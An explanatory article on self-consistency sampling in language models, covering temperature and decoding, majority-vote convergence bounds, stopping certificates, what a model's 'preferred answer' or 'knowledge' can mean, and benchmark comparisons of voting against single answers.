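# Self-consistency sampling and what it can show about a language model's knowledge

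## How a language model produces an answer, and what "preferred answer" can mean

Self-consistency sampling is a way to get an answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in each run, and keeps the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and showed that it raised accuracy on reasoning problems such as school mathematics.

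Researchers now also use repeated sampling to infer what a model "prefers", "believes" or "knows". If a model names the same city in 95 runs out of 100, this may show that it knows the answer, or at least that it has one, depending on what those words mean and how the 100 answers were generated.

### Next-token probabilities, greedy decoding and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. As Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the model does not supply a "best" word. A separate rule chooses the next token, and different rules produce different text from the same model. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating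 this until the rule picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. It involves no chance, so the same prompt should always give the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one per token, where each piece's length is its token's probability. Sampling is like throwing a dart at the line and taking whichever token it hits, while greedy decoding always takes the token with the longest piece.

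Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before a token is drawn. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, and at 2 they become 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. Near 0, the most probable token gets almost all the probability, and sampling approaches greedy decoding. Many systems also remove the least probable tokens before drawing, for instance by keeping only the top 40. Sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly only at temperature 1 with no tokens removed.

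### Reasoning paths and the answer distribution

Models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of buying three pairs of shoes at $40 each and two shirts at $20 each, with a 10% discount. The model writes that the shoes cost $120 and the shirts $40, for a total of $160, and that subtracting the $16 discount leaves $144. It could also have reached $144 by starting with the shirts or by discounting each item separately, or it could have made a mistake and reached a different number.

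So a text and an answer have different probabilities. One answer may sit at the end of a great many texts, each of them improbable. The answer distribution adds these up. For a question x, an answer a, and all the reasoning paths r that could lead to it,

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r, a | x)

The modal answer is the most probable answer in this distribution. The distribution depends on the prompt and the temperature, so *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) includes both in its notation. There are far too many possible reasoning paths to calculate the sum directly, but sampling can estimate it. Self-consistency turns the estimate into a single answer in three steps.

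1. Sample. Run the model m times on the same prompt at a temperature above 0. Wang and colleagues drew 40 outputs per question, at temperature 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
2. Extract the final answer. A short program throws away the reasoning and keeps the answer. For arithmetic, theirs took the first number after the words "The answer is".
3. Count. Return the answer that the largest number of samples gave.

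With aᵢ for the answer in sample i, and 1(·) equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the rule is

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

or, in words, the a for which the number of samples equal to a is largest. The usual name for this is a majority vote, though strictly it is a plurality vote, as *Slim-SC* (2025) notes. An answer with 30% of the samples wins if every rival has less. The share that the winner gets is the agreement rate.

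The counting step needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy with "144" and "$144.00", but two computer programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common, and a count of identical strings treats them as different answers. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, give this as a reason to work with the answer distribution itself instead of a tally. Their method is meant for code and proofs as well as short answers.

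### When greedy decoding and the vote disagree

Suppose a model can begin its reasoning with opening A, B or C, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Each opening and each answer is a single token, to keep the arithmetic short. After A, the model answers X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After B or C, it always answers Y.

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then X | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
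| A, then Y | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| B, then Y | 0.35 |
| C, then Y | 0.25 |

Greedy decoding takes A, because 0.40 is the largest of the three probabilities, and then X. The most probable complete output is also A followed by X, at 0.36. But the three outputs that end in Y have a total probability of 0.04 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.64, so Y is the modal answer and wins the vote with enough samples.

Greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable text. If A had probability 0.4 and led to X with probability 0.8, the greedy output would have probability 0.32, which is lower than the 0.35 for B followed by Y.

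The most frequent answer also depends on temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, Y's lead in the original example shrinks to 0.54 against 0.46. At 0.25, 58% of the draws begin with opening A and nearly all of those end in X, so X becomes the most frequent answer. The model itself is the same at each temperature, so a report of its "most frequent answer" means little without the temperature.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found a similar case in a real model. They took the greedy output of GPT-3.5, now an old model, sampled many new continuations from each token, and recorded the answers those reached. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until token 34 of the greedy text, where the distribution shifted abruptly to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Someone who read only the greedy output would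 have concluded that the model had the fact wrong, although most continuations sampled at the start gave the right name. This single case does not show how often greedy decoding goes wrong in this way.

### Measures of accuracy over repeated samples

Research on repeated sampling often uses three measures. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample. Cons@k is the accuracy of the majority vote over k samples. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. The following values are for the example above, at temperature 1 with five samples.

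| | If Y is correct | If X is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | wrong | right |
| pass@1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| cons@5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Coverage, 5 samples | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The vote amplifies the leading answer's advantage, even when that answer is wrong. Coverage is high in both columns because it measures only whether the right answer appeared at least once.

Despite its name, pass@1 takes many samples to measure reliably. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that scores for the same model differed by more than 3 percentage points between runs with 16 or fewer samples per question, and by about 1 point with 64. Pass@1 also differs from the accuracy of greedy decoding, although both describe a model that answers once. In the example, the two measures would give quite different impressions of the same model, so anyone comparing "one answer" with "the vote" has to specify whether the one answer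 is sampled or greedy.

High coverage is useful only if you can pick out the correct sample. This is the job of a verifier, which is anything that scores or checks candidate answers, such as a program that runs tests, a proof checker, a separately trained scoring model, or the same language model instructed to judge. Drawing N answers and keeping the one the verifier scores highest is called best-of-N. Xiao and Zhu compare it to a teacher who grades the work of N students and hands in the best one. Self-consistency uses no verifier and picks the most common answer instead.

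### Four things "preferred answer" can name

In the example, the model's "preferred answer" could mean X, its greedy output, or Y, its modal answer. Two other candidates come from outside the answer distribution.

A model's "preferred answer" can mean the one it rates highest when prompted to judge proposed answers. The researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the rating. These ratings often disagree with what the same model writes, a mismatch that *RankAlign* (2025) calls the generator-validator gap. Some of this mismatch is harmless. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request to name a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, and a good judge should accept both with near certainty. But nobody would expect a model to write them equally often,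 because the probability of writing an answer depends on both how correct it is and how common the word is. If a model writes "helium" most often, that is therefore no evidence that it would reject oganesson.

A more serious mismatch occurs when a model writes an answer that it then rates as wrong. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traced how such gaps arise in training. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. When the researchers trained them further on sentences that replaced the old answer with a new one, the models wrote the new answer but still accepted both as correct, so their ratings did not identify a single answer. The larger commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were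 also better at recognizing than producing real facts, such as old basketball scores.

The last possible meaning of "preferred answer" is the answer that can be read from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next-token probabilities. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from those numbers whether a proposed answer is correct, and then use it to score a list of possible answers. The highest-scoring answer can be one that the model almost never writes. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so its scores depend partly on the people who trained it, and calling its top answer the model's preference requires an argument that the greedy output does not need.

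These four can all differ on the same question. Self-consistency estimates the modal answer and none of the other three.

### Behaviour and knowledge

Behaviour here means what a model outputs under stated conditions, such as a given prompt, temperature and number of samples. To claim that a model knows something is also to claim that it holds information that explains the output and would show up under other conditions. The two need separate names because behaviour can change while the stored information stays the same. In the example, if Y is correct, the model answers correctly on most samples at temperature 1 but on only a minority at 0.25.

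There is no agreed definition of knowledge for language models. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, finds neither a clear account of what kind of knowledge they might acquire nor settled conditions for attributing it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) takes the practical way out and uses the word for what can be observed in a model's output. Three working definitions cover most of the experiments:

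- A model knows a fact if it gives the correct answer on most samples.
- A model knows a fact if it answers correctly across different phrasings of the question.
- A model knows a fact if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

Self-consistency can directly test only the definition by samples, which is also the closest to behaviour. *KScope* (2025) uses a related definition. It sorts questions by the pattern of a model's answers, and one of its categories is "consistent wrong knowledge". In ordinary English, that is a mistake the model makes reliably, not knowledge. The definition by phrasings is stricter, because remembering a sentence is different from having the information in it, a distinction made in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

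The definition by ranking comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which argues against testing a model by a single generated answer. That answer can change with the decoding rule or the wording, and a model may write a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a correct one. The definition doesn't specify the source of the scores, which may be the probabilities of writing each answer, the model's own ratings, or the output of a probe. A model can therefore count as knowing a fact under one kind of score but not under another.

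A common measure of ranking is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, then three of the four correct-wrong pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is perfect when every correct answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, even though anyone who read those scores as probabilities would be 98% confident in every wrong answer.

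## What a majority vote converges to: the mathematical results

By the law of large numbers, as a user draws more samples, the share that gives each answer approaches that answer's probability in the answer distribution. If one answer is more probable than every other, this modal answer will therefore win the vote once there are enough samples, whether or not it is true.

### How many samples the vote needs

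Suppose a question has M possible answers, and the modal answer's probability exceeds the runner-up's by θ. With n independent samples, the probability that the vote misses the modal answer is at most

(M − 1) exp(−nθ²/2)

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) derives this bound by comparing the modal answer with one rival at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least θ, and the rival can tie or beat the modal answer only if the average score is 0 or below. The probability of that is at most exp(−nθ²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent bounded numbers is to fall far from its expected value. Adding this bound over the M − 1 rivals gives the formula.

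If one of eight answers has probability 0.30 and the other seven have 0.10 each, then M is 8 and θ is 0.2. The bound is 0.95 at 100 samples, which guarantees almost nothing, but falls to about 0.13 at 200 and 0.002 at 400. This is only an upper limit, and the same theorem contains a sharper one that uses the probabilities themselves and not just the gap between them. It gives 0.03 at 100 samples.

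The lead affects the bound far more than the number of possible answers does. Getting the simple bound below 0.05 takes about 250 samples in this example, and about 990 if the lead is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Doubling the number of possible answers adds only about 40 samples. For questions with no limit on the possible answers, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves a version without M that declines more slowly.

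*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses the same formula to bound the probability that the vote is wrong, assuming the correct answer leads by θ. The proof is also the same, since it works for any leading answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also write about the number of samples that makes the vote "correct", but they mean only that the vote matches the mode.

### The vote margin

Whether voting helps on a question depends on the vote margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. If the answer with probability 0.30 in the example above is correct, a single sample is wrong 70% of the time. But the errors are split evenly among seven wrong answers, so the margin is 0.2, and a vote over 100 samples is right at least 97% of the time.

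Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.45, and the rest is scattered. A single sample does better than before, but the margin is −0.05 and a large vote does worse. The vote is right about 39% of the time with 25 samples, 29% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that when a wrong answer is the mode, the probability that the vote returns the correct one shrinks exponentially as samples are added. The rate depends on how far apart the two answers' probabilities are. Here they are close, so a vote of 25 samples is only about one percentage point less accurate than a single sample.

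You therefore cannot work out voting accuracy from single-sample accuracy. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored answers to a question, eight of them correct. A vote among nine answers drawn at random from the 20 is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. A log that records only whether each sample was right or wrong would look the same in both cases.

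When a question has only two possible answers, every error is a vote for the same wrong answer, so the margin is positive exactly when a single sample is right more than half the time. With 25 samples, majority voting raises an accuracy of 0.60 to about 0.85 and lowers an accuracy of 0.40 to about 0.15.

### How more votes can lower a benchmark score

A benchmark usually contains questions of both kinds. Suppose it has only two-answer questions, and a single sample is right with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half.

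| Samples in the vote | Accuracy on the easier half | Accuracy on the harder half | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The score first rises slightly, because the first few votes raise accuracy on the easier questions more than they lower it on the harder ones. It then falls, because accuracy on the easier questions can barely improve further while accuracy on the harder ones keeps dropping. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports this rise and fall and attributes it to the mix of easy and hard queries within a task.

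Ignoring ties, the score under unlimited voting is the share of questions with a positive margin. If every question in the benchmark had a single-sample accuracy of 0.65, the starting score would also be 0.65, and unlimited voting would raise it to 1. Questions with a negative margin are not rare in practice. Li and Long found that the most frequent answer was wrong on more than a quarter of the problems in one mathematics benchmark.

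### Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated errors

The two-answer result is much older than language models. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a jury that decides between two verdicts by majority. If the jurors' chances of being right are independent, and each juror is right with the same probability above one half, then a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 1 as it grows. (The first part holds for juries of odd size, which cannot tie.)

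The usual objection is that real jurors are not independent. They hear the same evidence, and a witness who lies convincingly misleads all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't solve this, because shared causes make votes correlated even when no juror influences another. The objection might seem even stronger for repeated samples, which all come from one model and share its tendencies.

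But the samples are independent once you fix the model, the prompt and the temperature. Each run makes its own random draws, so a wrong first answer does not make a wrong second answer any more likely. The correlation appears only across questions. In the benchmark above, a sample on a randomly chosen question is right with probability 0.65. If it is right, the question is probably one of the easier ones, and a second sample on the same question is right with probability 0.75. On any particular question, though, the probability is 0.9 or 0.4 whatever the first sample was.

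"Correlated errors" in repeated sampling therefore means that the mode is wrong on some questions. More samples cannot fix this because they come from the same distribution. Fixing it requires either changing the distribution, for example with a different prompt or another model, or selecting the answer by something other than its frequency.

Philosophers have revised the jury theorem along the same lines. If you hold fixed everything the jurors share, their votes become independent, but in some cases the shared evidence is misleading and each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The accuracy of a very large jury then approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share in which it favours neither side. For the benchmark above, that is 0.50, as in the last row of the table. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarize their version as "large crowds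 are fallible but better than small groups". The claim that large crowds are better requires an accuracy of 0.5 + x to be at least as common as one of 0.5 − x, for every x above 0. The benchmark fails this condition because it has many questions at 0.4 and none at 0.6, so larger votes do worse.

Samples can also be dependent in the literal sense. Mouzouni mentions that a provider may change the model while someone is collecting answers, and that the way servers batch requests can affect the output. If the correlation between samples is ρ, then n samples carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 25 samples are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than 10. Asking again within the same conversation also breaks independence, because the earlier answer is then part of the model's input.

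### Certificates of the modal answer

The error bound is hard to use because it requires θ, which the user does not know. Stopping when the lead looks convincing is also unsafe, since each extra look at the tally is another opportunity for a lead produced by chance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, keeps the probability of certifying the wrong mode below a chosen level no matter when sampling stops. In its basic form, the rule requires the leader to be reliably ahead of both the runner-up and all the remaining answers combined. This can be too strict. In the eight-answer example, the leader has a probability of 0.30, but the six answers behind the runner-up have a combined probability of 0.60, so the leader does not meet the requirement even though it is clearly the mode.

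Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid this by comparing individual answers. The user names an answer before sampling, and the method tests whether it is the mode. The test works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1 + λ each time the named answer appears and by 1 − λ each time the strongest rival appears, for some λ between 0 and 1. (The full method averages over several values of λ.) Against any fixed rival at least as probable as the named answer, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1/60.

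A strong rival may also not have appeared yet. CITE therefore computes a lower limit for the named answer's probability and an upper limit for the probability of any unseen answer, and it certifies the named answer only if the lower limit is above the upper one. Each limit fails with probability at most 1/60, as does the bet, so the chance that CITE ever certifies an answer that is not the mode is at most 5%.

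Ota and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples depends on the named answer's probability and its lead, and does not grow with the number of possible answers. They also prove that no other rule can do much better, except perhaps when the named answer is very improbable. On a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, where Qwen3-30B's answers were highly concentrated, CITE issued a certificate in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. By contrast, Mouzouni's own stopping rule, which identifies the mode when the number of possible answers has no limit, cannot stop before 53 samples at the 5% level. That is more samples than people usually draw per question when they evaluate a commercial model.

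These certificates are attractive because they need no answer key, but for the same reason they cannot certify truth. If a model gave the same wrong answer on every run, that answer would quickly be certified. A certificate establishes only how the model behaves, and Ota and colleagues explicitly distinguish being the mode from being correct.

Guaranteeing accuracy requires correct answers for at least some questions. Li and Long do this for the small model gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They use 659 problems with known answers to derive a 95% guarantee that the error rate of their chosen voting procedure is at most 10.9%. The error rate on the problems they had set aside was 3.9%. Such a guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to any individual answer.

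### What the agreement rate can show

In small samples, the agreement rate overestimates the modal answer's probability on average. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives an example with four answers whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With two samples, the agreement rate is 1 if they match and 0.5 if they don't. They match with probability 0.34, so the expected agreement rate is 0.67, which is 0.17 above the true value of 0.5. With eight samples the excess is still 0.04. The overestimate arises because the rate is calculated for whichever answer came up most often, and chance may have raised that answer's count.

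One alternative is to calculate the share of all sample pairs that match. This does not have that bias, but it estimates a different quantity, the probability that two fresh samples agree, which is 0.34 in the example. This probability always lies between the square of the modal answer's probability and that probability itself.

Even an exact agreement rate isn't enough to establish whether the modal answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban show that a limit on how concentrated the errors are would supply the missing information. If you know that no single wrong answer ever has more than 1/L of the total probability of being wrong, then a modal answer with probability above 1/L must be correct, because no wrong answer could reach that level. In the example with seven equally likely wrong answers, L is 7 and the threshold is about 0.14, well below the correct answer's probability of 0.30. In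 the example where a wrong answer leads by 0.45 to 0.40, that answer has three quarters of the total probability of being wrong, so the threshold is 0.75 and the leader is far below it. If all the errors fall on one answer, the threshold is 1 and no level of agreement is enough.

Computing L requires knowing which answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring it on questions with known answers and applying the resulting threshold to other questions. This works only if the errors on the new questions are at least as spread out as those on the measured ones. For models that read charts, they found typical L values of only 1.33 to 1.50, so the thresholds would be high.

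### Which answers count as the same

All of these results also depend on the rule for matching answers, which can change the winner. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and a model writes "0.5" with probability 0.25, "1/2" with probability 0.20 and the wrong answer "2" with probability 0.35. If the program groups only identical strings, "2" wins. If it treats "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer, one half wins with a combined probability of 0.45. Mouzouni proves that merging correct answers in this way never lowers the probability of the correct group, and may turn a negative margin into a positive one.

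Merging equivalent answers can also make the vote wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 7, with probability 0.40, and the model writes a wrong answer as "1/4" with probability 0.30 and as "0.25" with probability 0.25. The correct answer wins only if the program counts those two forms separately, because together they have probability 0.55. The merged count more accurately reflects what the model tends to answer, even though it gives the wrong result. For open-ended text, Mouzouni has another language model sort the responses, so the outcome also depends on how that model sorts them.

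## Benchmark experiments comparing the majority answer with a single answer

A majority vote beats a single answer on a benchmark only if enough of the questions have a positive vote margin. Researchers can't work out from a theorem how many do, so they measure the effect directly by testing a model on the same questions with both methods and checking the answers against a key.

The gain from majority voting depends partly on how the single answer is produced. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues found that the model UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random sample and 24.9% with a majority vote over five samples. The vote therefore gained about 5 points over a single sample, but only about 1 over greedy decoding.

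### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding as the baseline in their main experiments. They tested Google's UL2, LaMDA and PaLM, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Greedy decoding and the majority vote used the same prompts, which began with a few worked examples, eight for arithmetic. The researchers repeated the 40-sample vote ten times and averaged the scores, which hardly varied between runs.

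The table gives accuracy in percent, first with greedy decoding and then with the vote. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of four words after seeing examples that use only two words.

| Model | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1 → 7.3 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
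| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 → 27.7 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
| GPT-3, earlier version | 14.6 → 23.4 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 7.8 → 10.0 |
| GPT-3, later version | 60.1 → 78.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 70.4 → 73.4 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 → 74.4 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 65.8 → 70.8 |

PaLM's gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K means that the majority vote corrected at least 41% of greedy decoding's wrong answers. Many of these errors were slips. One problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy output subtracted the 20 miles but not the 15, and answered 40. Sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways.

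The weakest models gained little or nothing on the symbolic tasks. UL2 scored 0% on the last-letter task with both methods, and on a task about tracking coin flips it went from 50.4% with a single answer to 50.5% with the majority answer, about what guessing would give.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a vote among 40 answers would work as well if the answers weren't sampled from a single prompt. They shuffled the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, took the greedy answer each time and chose the most common one. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 17.1% to only 19.2%, while sampling 40 answers from one prompt raised it to 27.7%, so most of the benefit came from varying the reasoning.

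### Votes weighted by probability

A plain vote counts every sample equally. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to outputs that the model considered more probable. For an output of K tokens with probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the weight was

exp((1/K) Σₖ log pₖ)

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Averaging in this way removes the penalty for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% without them.

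The weights had almost no effect because they were nearly the same for every output. Suppose three samples answer 25, with weights 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and two answer 40, with weights 0.81 and 0.83. The totals are 2.43 and 1.64, so 25 wins, as it would in an unweighted vote of three to two.

Weighting by the raw probability of the whole output did much worse, at 59.9%. An output's raw probability shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.8, one output of 50 tokens has as much weight as about 70,000 outputs of 100 tokens, so a few short outputs can decide the result. This weighting also counts probability twice, since sampling already draws probable outputs more often.

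Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was poorly calibrated and could not distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions, which in their view explained why earlier researchers had trained separate models to score solutions. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because an average over all the tokens mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a wrong solution can be as fluent as a right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) examined a related average, of the model's uncertainty at each token, in solutions about 600 tokens long, and found that leaving out the token that stated the answer barely changed it. Asking PaLM to judge the solutions, or training a probe on its activations, might still have shown that it recognized wrong ones, but the weighted vote tested neither method.

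### Mathematics with later models

Voting still produces large gains on problems that are hard for the model but within its ability. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write long solutions before they answer. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) reports that one of these, s1.1-32B, averaged 44.3% with a single sample and scored 63.3% with a vote of 32 on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), voting over 512 samples per question raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 75.6% to 86.7% on another set of competition problems.

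Sampling more answers can add little when a model already gets nearly everything right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that taking 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 samples added 0.4 points on 250 questions that combine facts from several documents, which is one more correct answer. Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so these experiments don't test majority voting alone.

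A vote can also correct many answers and make almost as many wrong, leaving only a small net gain. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared greedy decoding with a vote among five sampled answers for two very small models, each at full precision and in a compressed version. On GSM8K, the full-precision Qwen model gained 1.5 points because the vote corrected 12% of the answers and made 10.5% wrong. Seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark gained between 1.5 and 7 points. The exception was the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, which lost 3 points because the vote corrected 4% of the answers and made 7% wrong.

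Yang and colleagues blame the vote itself for much of this damage and doubt that more samples would help. But in 80–90% of the cases where the vote replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. That is weak evidence that it was the model's most likely answer, so a larger vote might have had a different winner. Five samples per question are too few to tell whether the model's most likely answer was wrong or a wrong answer won by chance.

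### Questions that test facts

Wang and colleagues found some early evidence that voting helps with factual questions. Without access to any documents, PaLM's scores rose with voting from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, and from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. This benefit is less obvious than in arithmetic, where voting can plausibly correct slips, because factual questions may involve no steps to get wrong.

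Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, tested this more directly with MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used equals signs in the questions to sort the subjects into 18 that mainly require reasoning, such as physics, and 39 that mainly require recall, such as world history. They compared one sampled solution with the majority answer from 20. The table gives accuracy in percent.

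| Model | Recall, one answer | Recall, vote | Reasoning, one answer | Reasoning, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.6 | 81.7 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 87.1 |

All six gains are statistically significant. On recall questions, they are only one or two extra correct answers per hundred and require 20 times the computation. Five samples were enough to produce most of GPT-4o's gain on recall.

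Part of the gain for Qwen2.5-32B only made up for accuracy the model lost by writing out its reasoning. When Hoshino and colleagues told it to give just the letter of its choice, it scored 80.7% on recall, higher than with a single reasoned answer. The majority answer therefore beat the letter-only answer by about 1 point.

Hoshino and colleagues also read some of the solutions to find out how answers to a factual question could vary. One question asked at which stage of planning a program people carry out a situation analysis. One solution chose the stage of defining the program's goals, which is the expected answer, arguing that the goals depend on the analysis. Another chose the later stage of detailed planning. Both arguments sounded reasonable, so the model could reach either answer, and the vote returned whichever it reached more often.

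This makes the result less clear as evidence about stored facts. A model can answer a question like that by working out what sounds sensible, and the multiple-choice format shows it the correct answer, which it only has to recognize. The recall group also includes statistics and electrical engineering. The experiment shows that voting helps with more than calculation, but not that it retrieves facts a single answer would miss.

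### Hard science questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of the majority answer with the average accuracy of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised the overall score from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

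Both results can hold because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. If the most common answer is wrong, a single sample is right less than half the time, so a vote can lose at most 50 percentage points on that question. If the most common answer is correct and there are four options, its probability may be only a little above 25%, so a vote can gain almost 75 points. For example, if single samples are right 10% of the time on two questions and 40% on a third, where the correct answer is the most common, their average accuracy is 20%. A large vote gets only the third question right, so its accuracy is 33%, even though it does worse than a single sample on two of the three questions. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

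The average matters more to someone who only wants a higher score, but the count of questions is more worrying for someone who treats the majority answer as what the model "believes", because it means that these models usually favoured a wrong answer. Bahuguna set the hypotheses in advance and confirmed them on 151 held-out questions, so the pattern did not come from searching through the data. Llama's result is weaker evidence than Qwen's because Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

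Bahuguna tried to repeat the test with three reasoning models but could not get usable answers from them at an affordable cost. The results for s1.1-32B give a partial answer. This model gained 19 points on the AIME, but on GPQA Diamond a majority vote over 32 answers lowered its score from 62.1% to 60.6%, a loss equivalent to three questions. So the difference between the two benchmarks does not come only from using weak models. The answer format probably contributes, because wrong answers to a competition problem can scatter over many numbers, while each GPQA question has only three wrong options, which its writers designed to be plausible.

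### Yes/no questions without written reasoning

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, looked for gains in areas where no program can check the answer. They drew 25 samples per question from five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers. BoolQ, the common-sense test Com2Sense, and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training supplied 100 questions each, and the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam supplied 35.

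Majority voting did not consistently improve scores. On BoolQ, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 74.0% to 79.9% and Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, while the other three models stayed within 0.1 points of their single-sample averages. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each majority score is 8 to 10 points, so even the largest of these changes could be due to chance. On the forecasting questions, every model scored close to 50% with or without voting.

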